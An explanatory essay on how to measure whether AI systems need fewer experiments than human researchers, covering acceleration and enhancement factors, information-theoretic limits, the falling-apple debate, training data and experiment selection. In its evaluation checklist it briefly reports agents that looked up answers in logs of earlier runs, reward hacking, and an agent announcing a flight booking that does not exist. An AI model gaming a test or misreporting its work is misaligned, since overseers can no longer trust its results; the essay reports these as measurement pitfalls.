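# Do AI systems need fewer experiments than human researchers to make discoveries?

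## What to count when an AI is said to need fewer experiments

Researchers and engineers now use AI systems to choose, run and interpret experiments in fields from chemistry to software. Developers often claim that these systems reach a discovery with far fewer experiments than a person would need. This is a claim about sample efficiency, or how few experiments an investigator needs to reach a stated result. An experiment here is one test of the world that takes money, time or materials. Examples include a reaction in a flask, a training run for a machine-learning model, a single execution of a faulty program, and a move in a game whose rules the player does not know.

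People easily confuse needing fewer experiments with running them faster or running many at once. A laboratory with forty robots might find in a week an electrolyte that would take a lone chemist a year, and still waste most of its trials. Its sample efficiency depends on how many trials it used compared with how many the chemist would have used.

### The cycle of research

*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) describes research as a cycle. The investigator devises several competing hypotheses, designs an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, and carries it out carefully enough to get a clean result. The investigator then splits the surviving hypotheses into narrower ones and repeats the cycle.

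Platt took one of his illustrations from Francis Bacon, who wanted to know whether bodies have weight by their own nature or because the earth attracts them. Bacon proposed comparing a pendulum clock, which depends on weight, with a spring clock, which does not, then carrying both up a tall steeple. If the earth's pull weakens with distance, the pendulum clock should run slow at the top. One trip up the steeple would help decide between the two hypotheses in a way that a hundred more weighings at ground level would not, because both hypotheses predict the same readings there.

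The number of experiments needed depends heavily on the thinking done beforehand. Platt reports that the physicist Leo Szilard made a similar point at a conference in 1958. Szilard said that anyone who thought about how cells could make proteins would find about five possible ways, not fifty, and that a few experiments would then tell them apart.

Not all research fits this pattern. *Scientific Method*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that many philosophers have given up the idea of one method common to every science. Much laboratory work is also closer to tuning than to testing theories. For example, a chemist wants the temperature that gives the highest yield and may not much care why. The cycle still applies, with "the best temperature is near 80 degrees" as the hypothesis, but the chemist is trying to improve the yield rather than rule out a theory.

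### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text and computer code, at first by having it predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it produces a reply. By itself, it doesn't run experiments and can't carry the result of one into the next.

To do that, it has to become part of an agent. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. They divide an agent built on a language model into two parts, the model and the harness. The harness is ordinary software around the model. It assembles the prompt, passes the model's requests to tools, returns the results, stores what later steps will need and starts the next round. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code,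 a programming product of the AI company Anthropic, which is the harness around the model Claude.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), by staff of the British research funding agency ARIA, describes Albert, a system whose loop closely follows the cycle of research in simulated worlds with invented laws. Albert has several roles, each played by a language model. The first makes some opening observations. The second reads the record so far and proposes hypotheses, with an experiment for each. The third picks the hypothesis to test, and the fourth runs the chosen experiment. A fifth condenses the record when it grows too long for the model to read. The loop repeats until the third role judges the theory complete or 24 hours have passed.

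The number of experiments an AI agent needs depends on both the model and its harness, which matters for any comparison with people. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the two together. A harness that loses old results will make a good model repeat experiments, and the same model may need more or fewer experiments in a different harness.

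Many of the systems in this field are not language models. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm selects the experiments and automated equipment performs them. The algorithm is usually some form of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and picks the next experiment by its expected gain.

### Four quantities that are easy to mix up

Sample efficiency refers to how many experiments are needed. That number is meaningful only for a given target, such as a yield of 80 per cent or a correct statement of the rule behind a game.

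Throughput is the number of experiments that a laboratory or a computer runs per hour or per day, regardless of how much is learned from each one. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, ask laboratories to report both the rate the equipment could reach and the rate it did reach in use. The two can differ widely. Suppose a robot can prepare a sample every three minutes, but each reaction takes an hour and the robot has room for only four at a time. Its actual throughput is four samples an hour, although its theoretical throughput is twenty. Running trials side by side also means choosing each one with less information, since the investigator must choose the whole batch before seeing any result from it.

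Cost is a separate measure because experiments differ so much in price. Volk and Abolhasani want laboratories to report the materials used per experiment, including those used in steps such as cleaning the reactor, with separate figures for hazardous and expensive materials. An AI system also adds computing costs. Price also changes how people work. Platt thought that the million-dollar cost of running particle accelerators had forced physicists to argue over every experiment beforehand.

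The last quantity is the data used to train the model before it is applied to the problem. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish learning during training from learning while the model is in use, and only the second kind uses the experiments being counted. Training sample efficiency, meaning how little data a model needs during training, is therefore different from sample efficiency in experiments, though machine-learning researchers often call both "sample efficiency". A system can be very poor at one and good at the other. Large language models train on perhaps a million times as much text as a person encounters while growing up, yet a model that has learned the chemical literature may need only a handful of reactions to settle a question in chemistry. The reason would be prior knowledge, meaning whatever an experimenter already believes before the first experiment, which rules out many hypotheses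 in advance. Other people ran the experiments behind that knowledge, as they did for the knowledge in a chemist's textbooks.

### The acceleration factor and the enhancement factor

To put a number on sample efficiency, somebody has to run the same search twice, once with the AI and once with a baseline, the person or method with which the AI is compared. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, describe two ways of comparing the results. The acceleration factor fixes the target and compares the number of experiments:

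AF(target) = experiments the baseline needs to reach the target ÷ experiments the AI needs to reach it

A value of 5 means that the AI needed a fifth as many experiments as the baseline. A value below 1 means that it needed more. The enhancement factor fixes the number of experiments, n, and compares the best results found so far:

EF(n) = best result of the AI after n experiments ÷ best result of the baseline after n experiments

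Despite its name, the acceleration factor contains no time. Suppose that an AI reaches a target with 200 trials in one day, and that a person reaches the same target with 20 trials in seven days. If each trial costs $50, leaving wages and computing aside, the comparison looks like this:

| | AI | Person | AI relative to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials to reach the target | 200 | 20 | acceleration factor 0.1 |
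| Days to reach the target | 1 | 7 | 7 times faster |
| Trials per day | 200 | about 2.9 | 70 times the throughput |
| Cost of the trials | $10,000 | $1,000 | 10 times the cost |

The AI is seven times faster than the person but one tenth as sample-efficient. The gain in speed is the acceleration factor multiplied by the ratio of throughputs, or 0.1 × 70 = 7. All of the AI's advantage comes from throughput, and at the person's pace it would need 70 days. Whether its 180 extra trials matter depends on the price of a trial. They would cost $1.80 at a cent each and $9 million at $50,000 each.

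For the same pair, if the person has reached a target yield of 80 per cent after 20 trials and the AI's best yield so far is 60 per cent, the enhancement factor, EF(20), is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75.

Both measures have weaknesses, and those of the enhancement factor are worse. Adesiji and colleagues note that adding a constant to every result changes the ratio, even though neither method has learned faster or slower. If the AI finds a plastic that softens at 200 degrees Celsius and the baseline finds one that softens at 100, the enhancement factor is 2. In kelvins, the factor for the same two plastics is 473 ÷ 373, or about 1.27. The problem also limits how high the factor can go. When the baseline picks experiments at random, its typical first result is the median of all possible results, so the factor cannot be expected to exceed the best possible result divided by that median. Even an excellent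 algorithm will therefore score close to 1 on a problem where almost every recipe works.

The acceleration factor escapes both faults, but it depends on the target, and the effect can be large. Take random search as the baseline, and let F be the share of all possible conditions that fall short of the target. The chance that n random trials all fall short is F multiplied by itself n times. The search has an even chance of success once that product has dropped to one half, which gives

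n = ln(1/2) ÷ ln(F)

If one condition in a hundred meets the target, F is 0.99 and n is about 69. If one in a thousand does, n is about 693. If an AI needs 23 trials for the easier target and 63 for the harder one, its acceleration factor is 3 on the first and 11 on the second, even though the AI, the baseline and the laboratory are the same. Anyone who can choose the target after seeing the results can therefore choose which acceleration factor to report. Published acceleration factors from laboratories vary widely, partly because of such choices.

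### Questions to put to any claim

1. What counts as one experiment? A plate with 96 small wells could be one experiment or 96. In one of ARIA's tests each experiment carried a charge, and an agent that wrote and ran a whole computer program paid only the price of a single experiment, a rule that ARIA itself described as generous. Adesiji and colleagues add that published comparisons often leave out the experiments that researchers performed earlier, while building the system and deciding which range of conditions to search.

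2. Who is the baseline? It may be random choice, an evenly spaced grid, another algorithm or a human expert, and only the last of these bears directly on whether AI needs fewer experiments than people. When Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, call their system sample-efficient, for instance, they are comparing it with other automated methods. Factors for the same task and target can be chained. If an AI has a factor of 12 against random search and a chemist has a factor of 8, the AI's factor against the chemist is 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5. With a human baseline it also matters how expert the people were, what tools they had and whether they had any reason to save on trials.

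3. Did both sides start with the same knowledge? Volk and Abolhasani ask for the prior data behind a result as well as the number of experiments. Knowledge can also leak in by accident. In early runs of ARIA's system, agents that could see the logs of previous attempts sometimes looked there for the answer, and ARIA had to seal the runs off from one another. An agent that reads the answer in an old log will appear to need hardly any experiments.

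4. Did the count include failed runs? Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so developers usually run them several times, and some report only the best attempt. Suppose that each run uses 20 experiments and one run in five succeeds. A report of the successful run alone would give 20 experiments, while the average bill for one success is 100. The same goes for people, whose abandoned attempts seldom appear in print.

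5. Did anyone confirm the result on a held-out test, that is, on data or conditions kept from the experimenter and used only for the final check? One danger is reward hacking, in which a system raises the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Another is an agent's own report of success: in Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may announce a booking when the airline's database contains no reservation. Plain luck is a danger too, because the highest of 200 noisy measurements is likely to be one that erred upwards. A repeat of the winning experiment guards against luck, and Adesiji and colleagues hold that such confirming runs belong in the count.

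## How little evidence could be enough in principle

A series of experiments can distinguish only as many hypotheses as it has possible results. With information theory, the mathematics of how much a message can convey, we can use this limit to calculate the minimum number of experiments a problem requires, whether a person or a machine is solving it. This minimum is often surprisingly small, which is one reason some writers expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to need very little evidence.

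### The minimum number of tests

Suppose that an investigator has N hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and that every test has k possible outcomes. One test can produce k different records, two tests can produce k × k, and t tests can produce k^t. If the hypotheses outnumber the possible records, at least two of them can lead to the same record, and nobody reading it could tell which of the two is true. To be sure of the answer, the investigator needs k^t to be at least N, which gives

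t ≥ log_k N

where log_k N, the logarithm of N to base k, is the exponent that turns k into N. Take nine coins, one of them heavier than the rest, and a pair of scales. A weighing has three outcomes (left side down, right side down, level), so the floor is log_3 9, or two weighings. Two are in fact enough: weigh three coins against three to find the group with the heavy coin, then weigh one coin of that group against another. A guesser may get lucky in a single case, but when all N hypotheses are equally likely, no strategy does better than the floor on average.

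Programmers face the same problem when a working program breaks. Suppose they have made 1,024 changes since the last working version, each producing a new version, and one of them introduced the fault. Every version before the bad change passes a test, and every version from then on fails it. The programmer tests version 512. If it fails, the bad change is number 512 or earlier; if it passes, the bad change came later. Either way 512 candidates remain, and the next test cuts them to 256. Ten tests leave one candidate, and since log_2 1,024 is 10, no method can guarantee the answer with fewer. Git, the standard tool for tracking program versions, automates this search, which programmers call bisection. In an example in its manual, Git estimates roughly ten steps for 675 remaining versions.

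Bisection works so well because each test splits the candidates evenly. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, and less when one is nearly certain. If the programmer instead undid a single change to see whether the fault disappeared, the answer would almost surely be no, and the test would yield about 0.011 bits on average. Checking the changes one at a time would take about 500 tests.

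Real tests also make mistakes. Let each one give the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Before a test that splits the candidates evenly, each half has a 50 per cent chance of containing the bad change. Afterwards the chances are 90 and 10 per cent, and the doubt that remains, measured in bits, is

H(0.1) = −0.1 × log_2 0.1 − 0.9 × log_2 0.9 ≈ 0.47

The test supplies 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. Finding one change among 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the programmer needs about 10 ÷ 0.53, or 19 tests. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) derives the target number of tests for such searches this way. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of methods for finding a few defective items by testing many together, gives the same rate in bits per test when a test is equally likely to be wrong whether the true result is positive or negative.

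*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that high confidence requires extra tests on the immediate neighbours of the final answer, which are the hardest to rule out. For 99 per cent confidence, its formula adds about five tests here, though the formula is exact only for very large searches. Ordinary bisection, which ignores errors, would succeed only 35 per cent of the time with this test, because all ten answers must be right.

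The minimum number of tests rises steeply as tests get less reliable. At an error rate of 40 per cent, each test supplies about 0.03 bits of information, so the same search needs about 344 tests. At 50 per cent, a test is no more informative than a coin toss, so no number of tests is enough.

### What prior knowledge is worth

The minimum number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so an investigator can lower it by ruling out some candidates before testing. *Fonte* (An, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this for software faults. A change that never touched any code run by the failing test can't have caused the fault. Across 703 real faults, discarding such changes left an average of 12.4 per cent of the candidates. At that rate, about 127 of 1,024 changes would remain, and the minimum number of tests would drop from ten to seven.

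Knowledge also helps when it only makes some hypotheses more likely than others. If a programmer gives eight suspicious changes a 50 per cent chance of containing the culprit, one test can check that group. If the culprit is there, three more tests find it. If not, finding it among the other 1,016 changes takes about ten more. The average is about 7.5 tests. An and colleagues built a version of bisection that chooses each test to divide the total suspicion in half, rather than the number of changes. It took fewer steps than bisecting the whole history for about 98 per cent of the 130 faults they studied. Google's *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* uses the same kind of prior information and also allows for unreliable tests.

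If each test splits the candidates evenly, ruling out nearly nine tenths of them saves only three tests out of ten. By the same arithmetic, distinguishing Szilard's five ways of making proteins takes three yes-or-no tests, and distinguishing fifty would take six. But tests that split the candidates evenly are rare in science. Where each experiment can check only one hypothesis, cutting fifty candidates to five cuts the work by a factor of ten.

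Prior knowledge can also be wrong. In the example with eight suspects, finding the faulty change takes eleven tests instead of ten if it is not among the eight. If the programmer had ruled it out at the start, testing the rest would never find it.

Even a researcher who knows the candidate hypotheses and chooses tests skillfully can't distinguish between two that predict the same result for every available test. Each test supplies zero bits about which is true. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 essay by an anonymous computer scientist, gives the example of someone who says they have three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence can work out the third sibling's sex from that statement. More statements of the same kind wouldn't help, just as more weighings wouldn't have helped Bacon.

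### Three frames of a falling apple

A test can have more than two outcomes. A colour photograph with a million pixels, stored in the usual 24 bits per pixel, has 2^24,000,000 possible outcomes. By the count above, one photograph could separate more hypotheses than anyone will ever write down. Most of that capacity is redundant because neighbouring pixels look alike, but what remains may still be large compared with the information needed to write down the basic laws of physics, whose equations fit on a sheet of paper.

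Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, built on this contrast in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. In the story, the average IQ is 140 and physicists of Einstein's ability are common. The stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second, and after a month and a half people have about half a megabyte of data. After ten years of study, they have two leading theories, one of which treats the pattern as a picture of objects in five dimensions. When a second picture begins to arrive, its first 128 bits are enough to favour that theory over its rival.

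Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently, and that an ideal superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would do much better. He says that if it watched a falling apple through a webcam, it would think of general relativity by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. It would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the AI would be directly considering it. Three frames are the fewest that can show an object speeding up.

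Yudkowsky gives two reasons. The laws of physics are not very complicated, and mathematicians often invent the necessary tools before physicists have a use for them, as Bernhard Riemann did with the geometry of curved spaces. In the story, he also accepts that a discovery requires some minimum amount of information. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit unconnected with some quantity reveals nothing about it. But he argues that people use far more information than this minimum. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all on the data. It would require unlimited computing power.

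In a 2023 rebuttal, a computational physicist who writes as titotal took the passage to mean that a superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract one another, and a webcam can't show this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The camera shows two apples falling side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against the theory.

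Many other theories fit the same frames. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. The AI would have to assume an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view to prefer Newton's explanation. The AI would also have no reason to think that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because a fall of a metre or two barely changes the distance to the centre of the earth. A longer film would not help much either, because the two-thousandth frame mostly repeats what the first twenty showed.

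titotal finds general relativity further out of reach still, because its predictions differ from Newton's by amounts that only careful astronomy can detect. The post illustrates its argument with a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and then reveals that both came from computer graphics software whose code contained neither theory of gravity. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. For titotal this is the general lesson: scientists learned the laws of physics by isolating one variable at a time, and intelligence can't replace the experiments that did so.

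Readers who defended Yudkowsky pointed out that a picture contains more than motion. Shadows and reflections carry information about light, and the existence of apples and cameras suggests a universe that can support chemistry and life. They also thought it natural to imagine a large body outside the frame. Some argued that Newton's theory only seems simpler because people learn it first, and that a mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's equations about as simple. titotal replied that Einstein found his theory natural because he already knew about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, which a few frames of an apple don't reveal. A webcam also records only three colour values at each point, too few to reconstruct the spectrum of the light.

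Much of the disagreement is about the difference between listing a hypothesis and confirming it. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be on the list. titotal objected that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that what matters is whether the frames give any reason to believe them. The information floor quantifies the difference. In an earlier essay, *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky calculated that picking out one correct hypothesis among 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence. A mind that could consider a million hypotheses at once would need only about 7 bits to get the right one onto its list, but it would still need the other 20 bits from observation to identify which one was right.

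A good list of candidate theories saves experiments because it shows which experiment to run. A physicist with both theories of gravity can calculate that the sun should bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds under Einstein's theory and by half that under Newton's. Photographs taken during one solar eclipse can then distinguish between the two, which no number of falling apples could do. Arthur Eddington led expeditions to make this observation in 1919. Einstein said beforehand that he was sure of the result, and *Einstein's Arrogance* defends his confidence by arguing that singling out the right equations takes nearly as much evidence as justifying belief in them, so he must already have had plenty. One reader objected that most theorists are confident and wrong, and that Einstein may have been the lucky one history remembers.

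Titotal has the stronger argument about confirmation. The rival theories predict the same frames, so the frames alone can't provide the minimum evidence that Yudkowsky himself says is needed to choose between them. The weaker claim, that a superintelligence would at least think of general relativity, may be true, but nobody has a way to test it. Even if it is true, it gives little support to the idea that an AI could skip the experiments needed to confirm a theory.

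### Early discovery machines

After readers of Yudkowsky's story asked for a demonstration, SforSingularity (2009) offered two in *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University had built a program that used measurements of moving objects, such as pendulums, to find equations for quantities that stay constant during the motion. Adam, a robot developed at Aberystwyth and Cambridge, formed hypotheses about which yeast genes code for which enzymes and ran experiments to test them. SforSingularity argued that if such simple systems already beat people at narrow tasks, a superintelligence should seem more likely to manage the hard ones.

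A commenter called SilasBarta answered that a machine can look impressive if it is given 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and only has to find the last one. The Cornell team had reduced the scene to a few relevant variables, chosen heavy objects for which air resistance hardly mattered, and told the program to look for constant quantities. Physicists had needed centuries to learn that those were the right choices. Yudkowsky called the demonstrations "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that they did not support his claim.

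SforSingularity's strongest point was that the program found in hours an equation that a person working by hand might need years to extract from the same measurements. This is a gain in the speed of analysis rather than in sample efficiency.

### The cost of inference

Even when the data single out one hypothesis, somebody still has to find it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* distinguishes the most that anyone could conclude from a set of data from what a real system can work out in the time it has. For example, a modern cipher may use a secret key of 128 bits. A few dozen bytes of a message, together with their encrypted form, are normally enough to determine the key uniquely, so this evidence meets the information floor. But an attacker who tries the keys one by one may have to test up to about 3 × 10^38 of them.

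The essay's example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains all the information needed to find it, but trying every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the age of the universe. Better algorithms, however, have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. A better method can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed to infer an answer, but it can't reduce the minimum evidence required.

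According to the essay, intelligent systems avoid repeating long computations mainly by storing the results of earlier work. A child who has memorised the multiplication table, for example, no longer has to add repeatedly. On this view, stored knowledge makes up most of intelligence, so a superintelligence that knows nothing about the world is a contradiction. The knowledge has to come from training or from a designer, and building it takes many steps.

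Critics of the essay brought up AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached a superhuman level at chess and Go within hours or days, using only the rules and no records of human games. The author answered that AlphaZero had played millions of games against itself, which took a great deal of processing. Both points are accurate. AlphaZero replaced outside data with computation, which was possible because the rules of chess and Go let a computer simulate a game perfectly. Chemists have no such rules for an untried reaction, so they have to run the experiment.

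### Why models need so much training data

The imaginary AI in the falling apple example learns almost everything from almost no data, but existing language models seem to need far more data than people do. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood. The most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to more than a million times as many. Patel adds that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of life as preparation.

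This is a claim about training sample efficiency, and Patel considers several objections to it. One is that evolution gave people a head start. Patel answers that the human genome, with about three billion letters, is far too small to hold the terabytes of numbers in a large model. Evolution may have supplied good learning rules, but a person still has to do the learning. Another objection is that people also learn from sight, hearing and touch. Patel puts that input at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still well below what a model receives, and notes that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others.

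A further objection is that the brain is simply larger. It has roughly 100 trillion connections, while Patel puts the largest models at about 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Larger models do learn more from each token. Patel uses a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), whose study AI researchers call Chinchilla, to work out how much that could help. With P parameters and D training tokens, a model's average prediction error, or loss, is approximately

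loss = E + A ÷ P^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that would remain whatever the model's size and training, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. When a developer splits a fixed computing budget optimally between model size and data, the parameter term is β ÷ α, or about 0.82, times the data term, so the two terms add up to 1.82 times the data term. If the model then grows without limit, the parameter term vanishes, and the data term can rise to 1.82 times its old value without changing the loss. D can therefore shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that model size can't explain a gap of thousands or millions.

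The calculation holds for the case it assumes, but developers often train a model on more text than this balance suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The possible reduction in data is then larger. If the parameter term is three times the data term, an infinitely large model could match the loss with about 140 times less data, which is still far short of a million times less. The formula describes current models, so it can't be used to predict what a different learning method would achieve.

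Critics argue that most of the gap comes from comparing unlike things. A person who takes up driving or a video game already knows how objects move and what they are for, whereas a program often starts from nothing. Dubey and colleagues tested the value of such knowledge in 2018 by disguising the objects in a simple video game so that players could not recognise a ladder or a monster. People finished the original in under two minutes but took more than 20 to finish the most heavily disguised version. Hiding what the objects were had little effect on a program that had never relied on that knowledge.

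The critics also count sensory data differently from Patel. One estimate, based on measurements of nerve cells in the eye, is that a 12-year-old has taken in about 15 times as much visual information as the text used to train an advanced open model contains. That makes it hard to say whether people or AI models have seen more data. However, much of what the eye sees is repetitive, and people born blind reason well, which suggests that little visual information is essential to intelligence.

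Developers have also had little economic reason to use text sparingly, because it has been plentiful. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text, but new text has usually been cheaper. Researchers can use less data when they try to. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns a model of each game and uses it to plan, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours' worth of play. It needed extra computation to do this, and did very badly on some games that require long exploration.

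These replies narrow the gap but don't close it. No existing program can spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours, and a company that had one would have little reason to collect millions of miles of driving data. Patel also observes that even after their general training, models need large amounts of data to learn new skills. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a single kind of office work, while an educated person can learn a new programming language with far fewer teachers.

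### Costly training and cheap experiments

A model that was expensive to train may still need few experiments, because the minimum number depends only on the hypotheses that remain after training. Suppose a chemical reaction has failed for one of a thousand conceivable reasons. If a model's training allows it to narrow these to eight, three well-chosen yes-or-no experiments can identify the cause, whether the model was trained on a million words or a trillion. Developers pay for the training once and, as Patel points out, can then spread the cost over billions of uses, which no school can do with a student.

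Models can adapt quickly to new problems that resemble their training data. They can often follow an unfamiliar notation after a single example, or use an unfamiliar software tool after reading its manual once. This learning happens while the model processes its prompt, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. If a problem is so different from the training data that developers must retrain the model, many experiments are needed instead of a few, because models learn little from each training example.

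Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even a huge gain in sample efficiency achieves nothing if nobody has collected the relevant data, and that this is the normal situation outside programming. The internet holds an enormous record of programmers doing their work, because the code itself is the work, but for most other jobs it holds descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on such material to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Reed guesses that no AI company has data that would show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

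Simulation is the obvious substitute, and it worked for AlphaZero. Reed doubts it will work where the result depends on other people, since the simulator would have to contain the preferences the developer is trying to discover. Customers reveal what they will pay for only when someone offers it. Reed admits parts of this argument are guesswork. The argument is also about mastering whole fields, which requires far more than answering one question. An agent that can run its own experiments doesn't depend on what others have recorded, and can get the missing data from a well-chosen trial.

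Such an agent would still need experiments to get any information that its training didn't provide. ARIA's simulated worlds are designed to create this situation, because their laws are invented and no textbook describes them. An AI that needs very few experiments in organic chemistry, where it can draw on generations of published results, may therefore need many more in a field that people have written little about.

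## Choosing the next experiment

A program that chooses its own experiments usually scores each possible experiment based on the results so far, runs the one with the highest score, and then recalculates the scores. The three main methods differ in what the score measures. Expected information gain estimates how much an experiment will reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Disagreement-based selection finds the conditions where rival hypotheses' predictions differ most. Bayesian optimisation looks for the best result, such as the highest yield, regardless of which hypothesis explains it.

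### Two rate laws that agree at low concentrations

Suppose a chemist wants to know how the rate of a reaction, r, depends on the concentration of the starting material, C. The chemist considers two laws equally likely:

Law A: r = 2C

Law B: r = 10C ÷ (5 + C)

Under law A, doubling the concentration always doubles the rate. Law B describes a reaction that needs an enzyme, a protein that speeds it up. Once nearly all the enzyme molecules are occupied, adding starting material hardly raises the rate, which levels off towards 10. At low concentrations 5 + C is almost 5, so the two laws give almost the same rate. The chemist's instrument has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the chemist chooses the law whose prediction is closer to the reading.

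| Concentration | Rate under law A | Rate under law B | Chance of siding with the wrong law | Expected information gain (bits) | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 46% | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.67 | 37% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.86 | 13% | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 5.00 | below 0.001% | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 8.00 | below 0.001% | 1.00 | 0.35 |

One measurement at a concentration of 0.5 is little better than a coin toss for telling the laws apart. The chemist would have to average about 3,000 such measurements to distinguish the laws as reliably as a single measurement at 5.

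### Expected information gain

To calculate the expected information gain of an experiment, a program lists the possible results and works out how likely each one is, given its current beliefs. For each result, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate what it would believe afterwards and how much uncertainty would remain. It then subtracts the average remaining uncertainty from the present uncertainty:

EIG(x) = H(M) − Σ_y P(y | x) × H(M | y, x)

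Here x is the experiment, y is a possible result and M stands for the hypotheses. H is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits. It equals −Σ p × log_2 p, where p is the probability of each hypothesis. Two equally likely laws have an entropy of 1 bit. At a concentration of 2, either reading would leave the chemist about 87 per cent sure of one law, with 0.55 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0.55, or 0.45 bits.

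*A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* (Sverchkov and Craven, 2017) describes a simpler version for hypotheses that make definite predictions. Ideker and colleagues used it to work out which genes switch others on or off. For each possible experiment, their program groups the candidate gene networks by the result each predicts and calculates the entropy of the group sizes. With eight equally likely networks, the entropy is 1 bit if they split evenly between two results and 3 bits if each predicts a different result.

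The full calculation is often slow, because each hypothesis may contain unknown constants and the program has to average over all their plausible values. It also evaluates only the next experiment, so a series chosen this way isn't always the shortest possible.

### Looking for disagreement

Disagreement is easier to calculate than expected information gain. The disagreement score in the table, which Kabra and colleagues use in LLM-AutoSciLab, is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the rates that the rival laws predict. It is highest at a concentration of 20, so a program using it would measure there. Expected information gain is practically the same at 5 and at 20, because either measurement would settle the question. If the measurement at 20 cost ten times as much, 5 would be the better choice, but the chemist could not tell this from the disagreement score alone.

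A plain disagreement score also ignores measurement error and the probability of each hypothesis. A program using it could choose conditions where the instrument is unreliable, or test a law that earlier results have nearly ruled out. Even so, the score can work well. Atias and colleagues developed a method that finds the experiment on which two equally well-fitting models differ most. Sverchkov and Craven report that it performed better than the entropy method of Ideker and colleagues in tests on two signalling systems in human cells.

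### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation needs no theory of how the reaction works. Its statistical model gives a predicted result and a margin of uncertainty for each untested condition. The margin is usually narrow near conditions that the program has already tested and wide far from them. One common score is the expected improvement:

EI(x) = average of max(0, result at x − best result so far)

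Suppose the best yield so far is 70 per cent. The model predicts a yield of 72 per cent for one recipe, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 65 per cent for another, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The expected improvement is about 2.0 points for the first recipe and 3.8 for the second. The program therefore tries the second recipe, which has a lower predicted yield but a fair chance of being much better than anything found so far. After the test, it refits the model and recalculates the expected improvements.

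In the chemist's problem, a program searching for the fastest reaction would soon test the highest concentration, since both laws predict the highest rate there. That measurement would also happen to distinguish the two laws. But if the reaction were fastest where the laws agree, the program would keep measuring there, and its results might never show which law was right. That would be fine for a manufacturer who only wants the product, but not for a researcher who wants to predict what happens under other conditions.

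### The robot scientist of 2004

In 2004 Ross King and colleagues described a robot scientist that studied how yeast makes certain amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Its task was to find out which gene codes for each enzyme in that process. In each experiment, it took yeast that lacked one gene, grew it in a liquid containing chosen nutrients, and checked whether the missing gene slowed the growth. Each result ruled out some of the hypotheses about which gene codes for which enzyme.

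The robot chose experiments by their expected cost instead of their number. Sverchkov and Craven give the formula:

EC(M) = min_e [C_e + P(e) × EC(M_yes) + (1 − P(e)) × EC(M_no)]

EC(M) is the expected cost of narrowing the set of hypotheses M down to one. C_e is the price of experiment e, and P(e) is the probability of a positive result. M_yes and M_no are the sets of hypotheses that would remain after a positive and a negative result, respectively. The expected cost is zero when only one hypothesis is left.

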